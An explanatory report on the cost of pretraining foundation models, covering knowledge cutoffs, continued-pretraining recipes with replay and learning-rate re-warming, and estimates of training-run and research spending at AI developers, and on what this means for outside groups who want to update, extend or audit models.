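# The Cost of Pretraining and Who Can Update, Extend or Audit Foundation Models

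## What pretraining fixes in a model and why it has to be renewed

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains once on a broad collection of data and that the developer and others then adapt to many uses. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all run on such models. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University (2021) coined the name in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They chose the word "foundation" because the model is unfinished by itself and serves as the base for other people's systems.

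A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that combines them with the input text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights. The program reads text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next.

Training starts from random weights. The developer's computers take a passage from the collection, work out what probability the current weights give to each token that does in fact come next, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised those probabilities. They repeat this over the whole collection. What training pushes down is the average

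$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $N$ is the number of tokens. No person has to label anything, since the text supplies its own right answers, and so the collection can be as large as the developer can gather and process. This first and longest stage is pretraining. Facts come in as a by-product. A model cannot give a high probability to "Paris" after "The capital of France is" unless something in its weights ties the two together.

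A newly pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. Post-training, a set of later and usually smaller stages, teaches it to follow instructions, reason at length or behave in a chosen way. According to Anthropic's public summary of Claude Sonnet 5.5 (2026), pretraining on large and diverse datasets gave the model its language capabilities, and post-training made it an assistant that behaves as the company intends.

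### Why most facts enter in the first stage

A model sees most of its text during pretraining, and how well it learns a fact depends heavily on repetition. In 2024 Chang and colleagues inserted made-up facts into a model's pretraining data at intervals. According to *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), the model learned a little of each fact with every exposure and lost some of it in between. Frequent facts are therefore encoded strongly and rare ones weakly, according to *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), and the weakly encoded ones are harder to retrieve. *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) likewise notes that models take in a lot of knowledge during pretraining but do poorly on facts about obscure people and things.

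Timing seems to matter as well as volume. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* describes another experiment, in which researchers mixed question-and-answer pairs about some facts into the training data. Doing this during pretraining helped the model memorise other facts, for which it had seen no such pairs. The benefit did not appear when the researchers saved the pairs for instruction tuning, a form of post-training.

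Later training can still teach a model facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease, wrote ten paraphrases of each and fine-tuned eight models on them (fine-tuning means further training on a small, targeted set of examples). The models learned the facts. The researchers then changed the answers and trained the models again on the new version. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked whether a given statement was true, they accepted both the new answer and the old one, because the training sentences didn't include any statement that the old one was wrong. Writing ten tailored sentences per fact is manageable for 150 facts, but much less obviously so for everything that changes in the world in a year.

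### The knowledge cutoff

Once training stops, the weights stop changing. A model therefore has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its pretraining data contains little or nothing.

Claude Fable 5.1 went on sale on 1 September 2026. Its training data ends in June 2026, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.1*. On 19 July, Spain took the men's football World Cup title from Argentina, as PBS News reported in *Spain wins the World Cup by beating Argentina 1-0* (2026). The model's weights don't contain that result. If someone asks it who the reigning world champions are with web search switched off, the best possible reply is that the answer may have changed since June, and the most likely wrong one is Argentina. The model was already six weeks out of date on this point when it was released. Anthropic's *Models overview* also lists June 2026 for the newer Fable 5.2, so that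 model has the same gap.

Web search can answer that question because the answer has obviously had time to change. It helps less when nothing signals to the user or the model that the date matters. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. The model cited older, laxer American standards without any caveat. The European Union had made that level its legal limit in February 2024, some months after the model's knowledge appears to end.

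The cutoff is also less exact than a single date suggests. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested models without search access on 200 multiple-choice questions about financial news for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Each question had four options, so guessing scores 25%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 50 percentage points lower on the last four months of its test window than on the first four. Older models that predate all of those questions dropped by only about 4 points, so the recent questions were not much harder in themselves. GPT-6 Astra's scores reached their lowest point in June 2026, two months after the 30 April cutoff stated on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. OpenAI has disclosed that some of the training data dates from as late as August.

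Stated dates can also err in the other direction, depending on which date one reads. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives July 2025 as the end of the training data but only February 2025 as the end of reliable knowledge. Li and colleagues also estimated February 2025, but their estimate ranged from July 2024 to April 2025 when they resampled their questions. If a model has to see a fact repeatedly to learn it, one would expect a gap of some months between Anthropic's two dates, because little has been written online about events that happened just before the training data ends.

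Some models even appear to have more than one cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues scored answers to 1,713 questions about news events on a scale from 0 to 2. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Without inside information, they suggest that Anthropic may have pretrained the model on data up to early 2023 and added a more selective batch later. The share of questions the model declined to answer also rose after February 2023, from 29% to 47%, so part of the drop may reflect caution learned in post-training rather than missing facts. Asking a model for its cutoff is not reliable either. Grok 4, from xAI, gave November 2023, a year too early. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), the only firm limit is the release date, and even that holds only if the developer doesn't change the weights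 afterwards.

Pęzik and colleagues note that developers rarely make major updates to released models, partly because further training of a large model is impractical and partly because of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skill when a model trains on new data. Developers usually renew a model's knowledge by replacing the model.

### Updating, extending and auditing

A university, hospital network or government agency may want to update a model it did not build, so that the weights hold newer facts. It may want to extend the model to a language or field that the original data covered thinly, such as Yoruba or veterinary medicine. Or it may want to audit the model, which here means that people who did not build it and do not answer to its developer find out what it learned and why.

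The standard tool for both updating and extending a model is continued pretraining, in which the group takes an already trained model and resumes next-token prediction on new text. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists three uses for it: adding new domains, new languages and new periods of time. The survey treats post-training separately, as the way to align a model's behaviour and fit it to tasks. Some updates need less than continued pretraining. A search tool can supply a football result, and fine-tuning can insert a short list of facts. Pretraining becomes hard to avoid when there is a lot of new material and the group wants the model to reason with it unprompted, as with the lead limit.

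Auditors can find out a lot about what a model learned by questioning the finished model, as Li and colleagues did, but finding out why it learned it often requires evidence from pretraining. Some of that evidence comes from checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the developer saved partway through training. *LMEnt* (2025) used checkpoints and the training data to trace when a model acquired individual facts, a history nobody could have recovered from the finished model. The model learned some facts within the first 20,000 training steps, kept gaining and losing facts throughout training, and acquired the largest share in the last 20,000 steps.

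Checkpoints show when something happened, but to show what caused it, an auditor needs a second model that differs in only one respect. In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) used eight models of identical design, which another team had trained on web pages from eight different years, 2017 to 2024. They measured how much the eight disagreed about each of 16,239 test items and then followed those items through the checkpoints of six other models. Items that the yearly models disagreed about tended to be learned late, and by the end of training the six models did better on them than on the stable items, by 7.3 points on average. Most of that lead reflected how difficult the items were, and 1.4 points remained after fuller controls. The result is modest, but the study would have been impossible if nobody had pretrained eight models for comparison. Su and colleagues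 also cite a more direct test by Shao and colleagues (2026), who took a model's training data and removed documents that give the same text in two languages. Translation got worse, but the ability to answer questions across languages mostly survived.

Updating, extending and auditing a model can all require pretraining. For updates and extensions, the need grows with the amount of new material. Audits require it when the question is about causes.

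### What developers release

Whether an outside group can attempt any of this depends on what the developer hands over. There are three broad grades.

- Access through a service. The weights stay on the company's computers, and outsiders send in text and get text back. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are available only in this way. Anthropic describes its training data as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic sources.
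- Open weights. Anyone can download the weights, run them and train them further, but the data and the training code may remain secret. The Qwen models from Alibaba and the DeepSeek models, both Chinese, belong here.
- Fully open. The developer publishes weights, training data and code, and usually intermediate checkpoints. OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, are the best-known examples, and both were among the six models that Su and colleagues followed.

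People often call the middle grade "open source", which hides the difference that matters most to an auditor. Li and colleagues searched the official documents for the four Qwen models they tested and found no knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training data ends, for any of them, so they had to infer it from test scores. Even when the training data is public, Davidson and colleagues point out, there is so much of it that estimating how often a particular fact appeared is close to impossible.

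### How the concern arose

Concern about who gets to build these systems predates today's chatbots. In *The De-democratization of AI* (October 2020), Ahmed and Wahed examined who had written 171,394 papers at 57 computer science conferences. They took 2012 as the turning point, when a neural network trained on graphics chips won the ImageNet image-recognition contest and researchers turned to methods that need far more computing. They used conferences outside AI to estimate what would have happened without that shift. Compared with that baseline, large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference, and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer. They called the cause a "compute divide".

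The shift in authorship is better supported than the claim that computing caused it. The evidence for that claim comes from the words in the papers, which show that large firms worked more on deep learning than universities did. Ahmed and Wahed attribute the divergence to computing only "in part", and they describe two other advantages of the firms, private datasets and the money to hire scientists away from universities (180 professors left North American universities for large firms between 2004 and 2018). Their study counted papers about AI in general and did not measure who could train a large model.

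Bommasani and colleagues took up that narrower question a year later. They wrote that foundation models had been built "almost exclusively in industry", with the Allen Institute for AI as a notable exception. They saw the field retreating from the sharing of code and data that had helped it grow. Outsiders could use GPT-3 only through a service with limited access, and OpenAI had withheld the training data of its predecessor, GPT-2. Google's BERT was available to download, but most researchers could not have trained it or anything like it, which Bommasani and colleagues attributed to the cost of computing and the difficulty of the engineering.

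They also considered the reply that academics could study small models or take apart the ones companies release. They agreed that some good work could come of this, but certain abilities had appeared only in large models, such as learning a new task from a description in the prompt. Finding a flaw in a released model also might not show researchers how to build one without it. They expected the gap between private and open models to stay large or grow, and thought that even startups would struggle to keep up with the biggest technology companies. They were too pessimistic about startups, since OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the firms they had in mind, now sell some of the most capable models.

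## What a pretraining run costs

Most of the cost of a pretraining run is chip time. Anyone can estimate this cost from five numbers: the number of weights in the model, the number of training tokens, the speed of the chips, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the hourly price of a chip. The estimate is rough, but it's easily good enough to distinguish a run that a university department could pay for from one that only a few companies could.

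### From weights and tokens to dollars

Engineers measure the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. When a model reads a token, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so reading costs about 2 FLOP per weight. Training also has to work out which way to shift each weight. The computers do this by going backwards through the model's layers, and at each layer they need two results: how the error depends on that layer's weights, and how it depends on the layer's inputs, which they pass to the layer below. Each result costs about as much as reading did, which adds another 4 FLOP. For a model with $N$ weights and $D$ tokens of training text, the total is

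$$C \approx 6ND$$

This leaves out attention, the step that compares tokens with one another. Attention adds little for ordinary passages and more for very long ones.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second when it works with 16-bit numbers. Real runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. The share they do achieve is the utilisation. The cost in dollars is then

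$$\text{cost} = \frac{6ND}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

where a GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, price runs with the same equation. They wrote the analysis for Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks the computing behind AI.

Suppose utilisation is 35% and an hour costs $2. One chip then gets through about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour.

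Run A trains a small model with 7 billion weights on 4 trillion tokens. It needs 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹²) = 1.68 × 10²³ FLOP, which takes about 135,000 GPU-hours and costs about $270,000. A group with 256 chips would finish in 22 days.

Run B uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It takes about 400 million GPU-hours, or twelve weeks on 200,000 chips, and costs about $800 million. Run B uses about 3,000 times as much computing as Run A.

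Both totals are uncertain because they depend on the assumed utilisation and hourly price. Denain and Wu treat anything from 15% to 35% as plausible utilisation for pretraining on the H800, a chip with the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections, and they let the hourly price vary from $1.50 to $3. Across those ranges, Run A costs from about $200,000 to about $940,000, and Run B from $600 million to $2.8 billion. Recorded usage suggests that the formula is at least roughly right. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the Allen Institute for AI used 246,513 H100-hours to build the base of the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3. That is a little under twice Run A's hours, and it includes some training after the main pretraining stage.

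### Two complications

The formula works when every weight takes part in processing every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, this isn't so. The designers divide many of the weights into blocks called experts, and a small router inside the model sends each token to only a few of them. For these models $N$ should be the number of weights active on each token. A model with 600 billion weights that uses 40 billion at a time costs roughly as much to train, per token, as an ordinary model with 40 billion. (The saving is somewhat smaller in practice, since the chips still have to hold all 600 billion weights and pass tokens back and forth between experts.)

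A model's total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to its training cost. At Run B's prices, training a 6-trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens would cost about $1.2 billion if the model used all its parameters on each token, but about $120 million if it used a tenth of them.

In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, the model writes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Writing an attempt requires no backward step, so it takes only about 2 FLOP per weight per token. But the model writes one token at a time, and the chips spend most of each step fetching weights from memory. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix.

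The Olmo 3 records point to the lower range. In reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-weight reasoning model, the chips that update the weights processed about 18.7 billion tokens. By the pretraining formula, those tokens would take about 2,900 GPU-hours at 35% utilisation. The post-training specific to that model, most of which was reinforcement learning, took 96,561 GPU-hours, which implies a utilisation of 1 or 2%. Morrison and colleagues explain that utilisation was low because the attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, and the chips that update the weights sat idle about 75% of the time while they waited for other chips to finish writing.

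This didn't change the total much for Olmo 3, where pretraining took about 1.05 million of the 1.22 million GPU-hours in the final runs of the 32-billion-weight models. The effect could be much larger for companies that use reinforcement learning more heavily. If reinforcement learning made up a big part of Grok 4's training, $800 million is too low for Run B.

### How the largest runs became so expensive

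*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of the final training run, the run that produced the released model, for 41 models from late 2015 to the end of 2023. Each ranked among the ten most compute-intensive models when it came out.

Their preferred method starts from the fact that a company still owns its chips when a run ends. The run costs only the value that the hardware loses in the meantime, plus electricity. They assumed that hardware loses value as fast as newer chips improve on it, which leaves it worth about 72% of its purchase price after a year. For hardware worth $V$ per chip at the start of a run of $H$ chip-hours, the loss is approximately

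$$V \times \frac{H}{8760} \times 0.32$$

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss. On this basis GPT-4 cost $40 million and Google's Gemini Ultra $30 million, and the cost of frontier runs grew 2.4 times a year (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9).

The second method multiplies chip-hours by the public rental price, as the calculations for Runs A and B do. It gave nearly the same growth rate, 2.5 times a year, but costs about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues expected this method to overestimate costs, because large developers either own their chips or rent them on private terms. The growth rate is therefore fairly reliable, but the cost of any single model depends a lot on who is paying. A university that rents from a cloud provider would pay closer to the higher figure.

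A company that has to buy the hardware needs much more money up front. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times their estimate for the training run itself. The company can then spread that cost over many later runs and products.

They also projected that the most expensive publicly announced run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. That projection has held up well. Their trend line puts the cost at roughly $310 million in July 2025, when Grok 4 came out. Run B's $800 million is a rental figure, and halving it to match their preferred method gives $400 million, slightly above the trend.

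More recent estimates of growth are higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs are rising by a factor of 3.5 a year. It also estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and that the performance a dollar of AI chips buys has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives about 3.4, which is close to the estimated growth in costs. Cottier and colleagues covered an earlier period and included other kinds of AI besides language models, which probably explains some of the difference between their estimate and Epoch AI's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also puts growth in training computing at a factor of 5 a year, and calculates that if this continued, the largest runs of 2030 would use roughly 3,000 times as much computing as today's.

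### The largest runs known in late 2026

In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although the model was more than a year old. This is odd because growth of 5 times a year from July 2025 would have brought the largest run to around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, ten times Run B. The hardware for a run that size exists. The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At 35% utilisation it could complete Run B in eleven days and a run ten times larger in under four months.

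One possible explanation is that companies have made such runs without disclosing enough for anyone to estimate their size. Epoch AI counts only publicly announced models whose training compute it can estimate. The first of these above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3 in February 2025, and Epoch extrapolated that there would be about 30 by the start of 2027.

The other possibility is that companies found better uses for the chips. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the news outlet Transformer, notes that Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Transformer also reported that the big companies had invested heavily in efficiency. Both explanations are probably partly right, but it is hard to say how much each contributes without disclosure from the companies.

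In April 2026 Elon Musk said that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion weights and one with 10 trillion, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Grok 5, which Musk had earlier described as a 6-trillion-weight model, had not been released by 7 December. Musk did not say how many of those weights are active for each token or how many tokens the models will be trained on, so nobody outside the company can work out what the runs cost.

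### The final run is the smaller part of the bill

Everything so far concerns the final training run. Before that run, a developer tests data mixtures, settings and designs at smaller scale, abandons some runs halfway and trains models it never releases. In a podcast quoted by Transformer, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explained that a company wants to know its algorithm is right before it bets a large run on it.

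Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' research computing went into final training runs. The Allen Institute's measurements for Olmo 3 allow a comparison with a fourth developer.

| Developer | Period | All research and development computing | Share in final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
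| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| Allen Institute for AI | Olmo 3 project | 8.34 million GPU-hours | 17.8% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and the figures for their total spending come from their listing documents. To estimate the other half of the ratio, the cost of final training runs, Denain and Wu took the models that each company released over a year, starting one quarter after the spending period to allow for the delay before release. They estimated the FLOP in each final run, including post-training, and converted it to dollars with the cost equation. They repeated the conversion 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, price and any undisclosed FLOP counts.

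The results are uncertain, especially for MiniMax. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated spending on final runs, and the 90% interval for that model's cost is $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is a lower bound, because Denain and Wu could not also remove the research that went into Hailuo. The gap between MiniMax and Z.ai is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between them.

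OpenAI's figure rests on weaker evidence, since its total comes from investor documents that journalists saw in 2024. These listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. GPT-4.5 was the most expensive of the models, and Epoch estimated that its run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The run would have cost $130 million if every input were at the low end and $1.2 billion if every input were at the high end. Neither extreme is likely, but the 9.6% could easily be off by a factor of two. Even if the true share were twice as large, four-fifths of the money would have been spent on things other than final runs.

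All three shares are also shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

The Olmo 3 estimate is the most reliable of the four because Morrison and colleagues used the project's own GPU-hour figures. Experiments, failed runs and other development took 6.85 million of the 8.34 million hours, or 82.2%. At $2 per GPU-hour, the final runs cost about $3 million and all 8.34 million hours cost about $17 million. The total excludes another 4.9 million GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer, where the team generated synthetic training data on AMD chips that are not directly comparable with H100s.

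Development's share of the hours varied by stage. It was 68.5% in pretraining, where the final runs are very large, 97.5% in mid-training, a shorter stage on more carefully chosen data, and 91–93% in reinforcement learning. The share was about 50% for an earlier set of models from some of the same researchers, which used a simpler process centred on pretraining. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of stages, since each has its own settings and data choices to test.

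Older estimates look too low compared with the shares in the table. Cottier and colleagues assumed, based largely on models from 2020 to 2022, that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much computing in total as its final run. The table implies 4.4 to 10.4 times. The comparison isn't exact, because a company's research budget also covers work unrelated to the models it releases, but Olmo 3 was a single project and its ratio was still 5.6. At that ratio, Run A costs about $1.5 million for a group that has to work out its own recipe.

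A group that already has a good recipe can skip much of this. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the frontier should therefore put a larger share of their computing into final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it. The reasoning seems sound to the extent that leading developers' methods leak or are published.

Developers pay for research staff as well as computing. For four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in more depth, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, research staff accounted for 29–49% of the development cost, counting equity. Energy accounted for only 2–6%.

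### What the companies spend in a year

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. At that rate, the company spends the price of Run B in about a week and the price of Run A in under four minutes.

Much of this money pays for serving customers. Press reports, as Epoch AI reads them, suggest that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on computing for serving customers. If research and training take half of Anthropic's current computing spending, and final runs take 10–20% of that half, Anthropic is now spending $2–4 billion a year on final runs. Both shares are guesses based on other years or other companies.

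Even Anthropic can't get all the chips it wants on good terms. About $5.0 billion of its computing in the third quarter came under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts, according to a stock-market filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company has committed to spend about $895 billion in the future, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). A small group that needs chips for a single month can't sign a multi-year contract, so $2 an hour may be too low an estimate for it.

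OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At the end of 2025, it had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (90% interval 1.3 to 2.2 million), and Anthropic to about 1.2 million (0.8 to 1.7 million). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably had under half.

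### Why a fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper

While the largest runs have become more expensive, the cost of matching any particular older model has fallen quickly, partly because chips are cheaper. By December 2025 the largest data center could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month, according to *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Better algorithms and data also reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from the data.

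Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is that the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. That range is wide enough to change who could afford to train a given model. If a model as good as Grok 4 costs $800 million to train now, then after three years at the low end of the interval it would cost $100 million, still more than almost any university could afford. It would cost $800,000 at Ho's best guess and about $6,000 at the high end.

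Other estimates also vary widely. An influential 2024 study put the rate at about 3 times a year, using data on pretraining from 2012 to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. It included post-training and tracked only the models that reached each level of ability with the least computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models directly and found a range of 2 to 400 times, with a median near 10, but it calls this method quite unreliable.

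Ho considers "several times per year" a well-supported rate of improvement in training efficiency and any specific number doubtful, which seems right. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. The difference is better explained by OpenAI already having more efficient methods than xAI than by a fivefold gain in one month, which would amount to 5¹² (about 240 million) times a year.

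Both trends can hold because ability depends on the product of efficiency and computing. If efficiency rises tenfold in a year, a developer can match last year's model with a tenth of the computing, or use 5 times as much computing and get a model that would have taken 50 times as much with the old methods. The leading companies have mostly done the second. They have a commercial reason to, because the price of running a model at a fixed level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). A company that only made last year's model more cheaply would be selling it for a small fraction of last year's price.

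Some of the savings also depend on another developer having already paid for a large model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a bigger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of Google's BERT and took about 3% as much computing to train. Estimates of algorithmic progress typically include the cost of training the small model but not the large one. Distillation helps a developer catch up with the larger model but not surpass it.

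Small groups may also benefit less from better algorithms than large companies do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as runs get larger. One was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The other was a better balance between the number of weights and the amount of data. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP, a little below Run A, gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. The exact figure is unreliable because it lies about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments. If the pattern is right, though, a group that can afford only very small runs would improve much more slowly each year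 than the headline rates.

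## Updating a model by continuing its pretraining

A group that wants newer facts in a model's weights can either retrain from random weights on the old and new text together or continue the model's pretraining on the new text. Cost is proportional to the number of tokens, so continuing is much cheaper when there is much less new text than old. For instance, Run A's model was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and a carefully filtered year of web pages might add 6 billion.

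A model that simply resumes training on new text tends either to learn little from it or to learn it but forget what it learned from the old text, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Most research on continued pretraining is about how to avoid both problems.

### The procedure

Each training step moves the weights $\theta$ a little way against the gradient $g_t$, the direction in which the error rises fastest:

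$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t$$

The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets how far they move. (Real training programs rescale $g_t$ first, but $\eta_t$ still controls the size of the step.) A developer usually raises the rate from zero to a peak over the first 1% or so of training and then lowers it along a cosine curve,

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

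where $t$ counts steps since the peak, $T$ is the number of steps left at that point, and $\eta_{\min}$ is often a tenth of $\eta_{\max}$. Big steps early on cover a lot of ground, and small ones at the end let the weights settle. A finished model has therefore stopped at a rate that is too low for absorbing hundreds of billions of new tokens.

The standard way to continue pretraining is to load a checkpoint, raise the learning rate again (re-warming), train on the new text with some of the old text mixed in (replay), and lower the rate as before. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens without each of these steps. The starting model had 405 million weights and had trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, an English collection from 2020. The new text was either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama,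 a 2023 English collection from similar sources, or 200 billion tokens of German web pages.

Models learned the new text best when their learning rate was raised and then lowered again. A model whose rate stayed at its final low value forgot the least but learned the new text less well. Raising the rate and keeping it at the peak also led to poorer learning. A higher peak increased both learning and forgetting. The length of the climb made no lasting difference, although jumping straight to the peak caused a temporary spike in error. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023), a preliminary version of this work, had already studied raising the rate again, known as re-warming, on a model of similar size.

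Re-warming makes replay necessary because bigger steps overwrite more of what the model had learned. The table gives the average loss $L$ on held-out text, where lower is better. Before any update, the model's loss on the Pile was 2.17. Ibrahim and colleagues kept the total number of tokens fixed, so every replayed token replaced a new one.

| Share of replayed text | Pile, after SlimPajama | SlimPajama | Pile, after German | German |
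|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Full retraining on both | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

The German column shows how severe forgetting can be. The model's loss on English text rose from 2.17 to 3.56, which means it typically gave the correct next token about a quarter of the probability it had given before. Replaying just 1% of old text reversed about half of that increase and left the German results almost unchanged.

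The recipe also worked in a larger model, though it was tested there only on the milder change, from the Pile to SlimPajama. With 10 billion weights and 5% replay, the continued model reached an average loss of 1.89 across the old and new text, against 1.87 for a model trained from scratch on both. The update took 300 billion tokens and the full retraining 600 billion, so the update used half as much compute. The ratio was one half because the two collections were the same size, whereas a real update would usually involve much less new text than old.

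### A hundred monthly updates

A model in use would need updating repeatedly, so a single change of dataset is a fairly easy test. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) used 114 releases of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on 110 billion tokens from the first release, then updated it on about 2.9 billion tokens from each of the 113 later releases. They also trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs roughly two years apart, and used the most recent one as the benchmark for each month.

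The seven models trained from scratch used 1.16 trillion tokens in total, 2.6 times the 440 billion used by the continued model. With the right settings, the continued model's loss on held-out pages from past months was practically the same as that of the models trained from scratch. On pages from the current month its loss was about 0.02 lower, partly because the models trained from scratch were up to two years out of date.

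In the monthly updates tested by Li and colleagues, an even split between new text and replayed text from past months worked best, with a peak learning rate that fell from one update to the next. Without replay, the loss on past months ended up about 0.08 higher, and the models forgot a lot after a few years. Giving every past month an equal share of the tokens protected old knowledge, but by the hundredth month it left only 1% of the tokens for new text, and the model fell behind on current pages. When the peak learning rate stayed the same across updates, the best value was about 30 times lower than in the initial training. Ibrahim and colleagues had recommended returning to roughly the original peak, and Li and colleagues attributed the difference to their own updates being smaller and more frequent.

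The 2.6-fold saving depends on needing a current model throughout those eleven years. The last of the seven models trained from scratch used 220 billion tokens, half as many as the continued model. Someone who needed a model only in July 2024 would have spent less by training that one from scratch. When Li and colleagues cut the continued model's budget to 220 billion tokens, it did worse than the series trained from scratch on both past and current pages.

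No single recipe matched retraining on every test. Replay, in which half of each update was older text, helped with questions about mathematics and with the documentation of NumPy, an old Python library. It hurt results for PyTorch, a library released in 2016, because much of the older text was from before PyTorch existed. On a set of 22 general tasks, the continued models scored between 48.8 and 50.1, and the last retrained model scored 50.6.

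### Six open models and a year of new web pages

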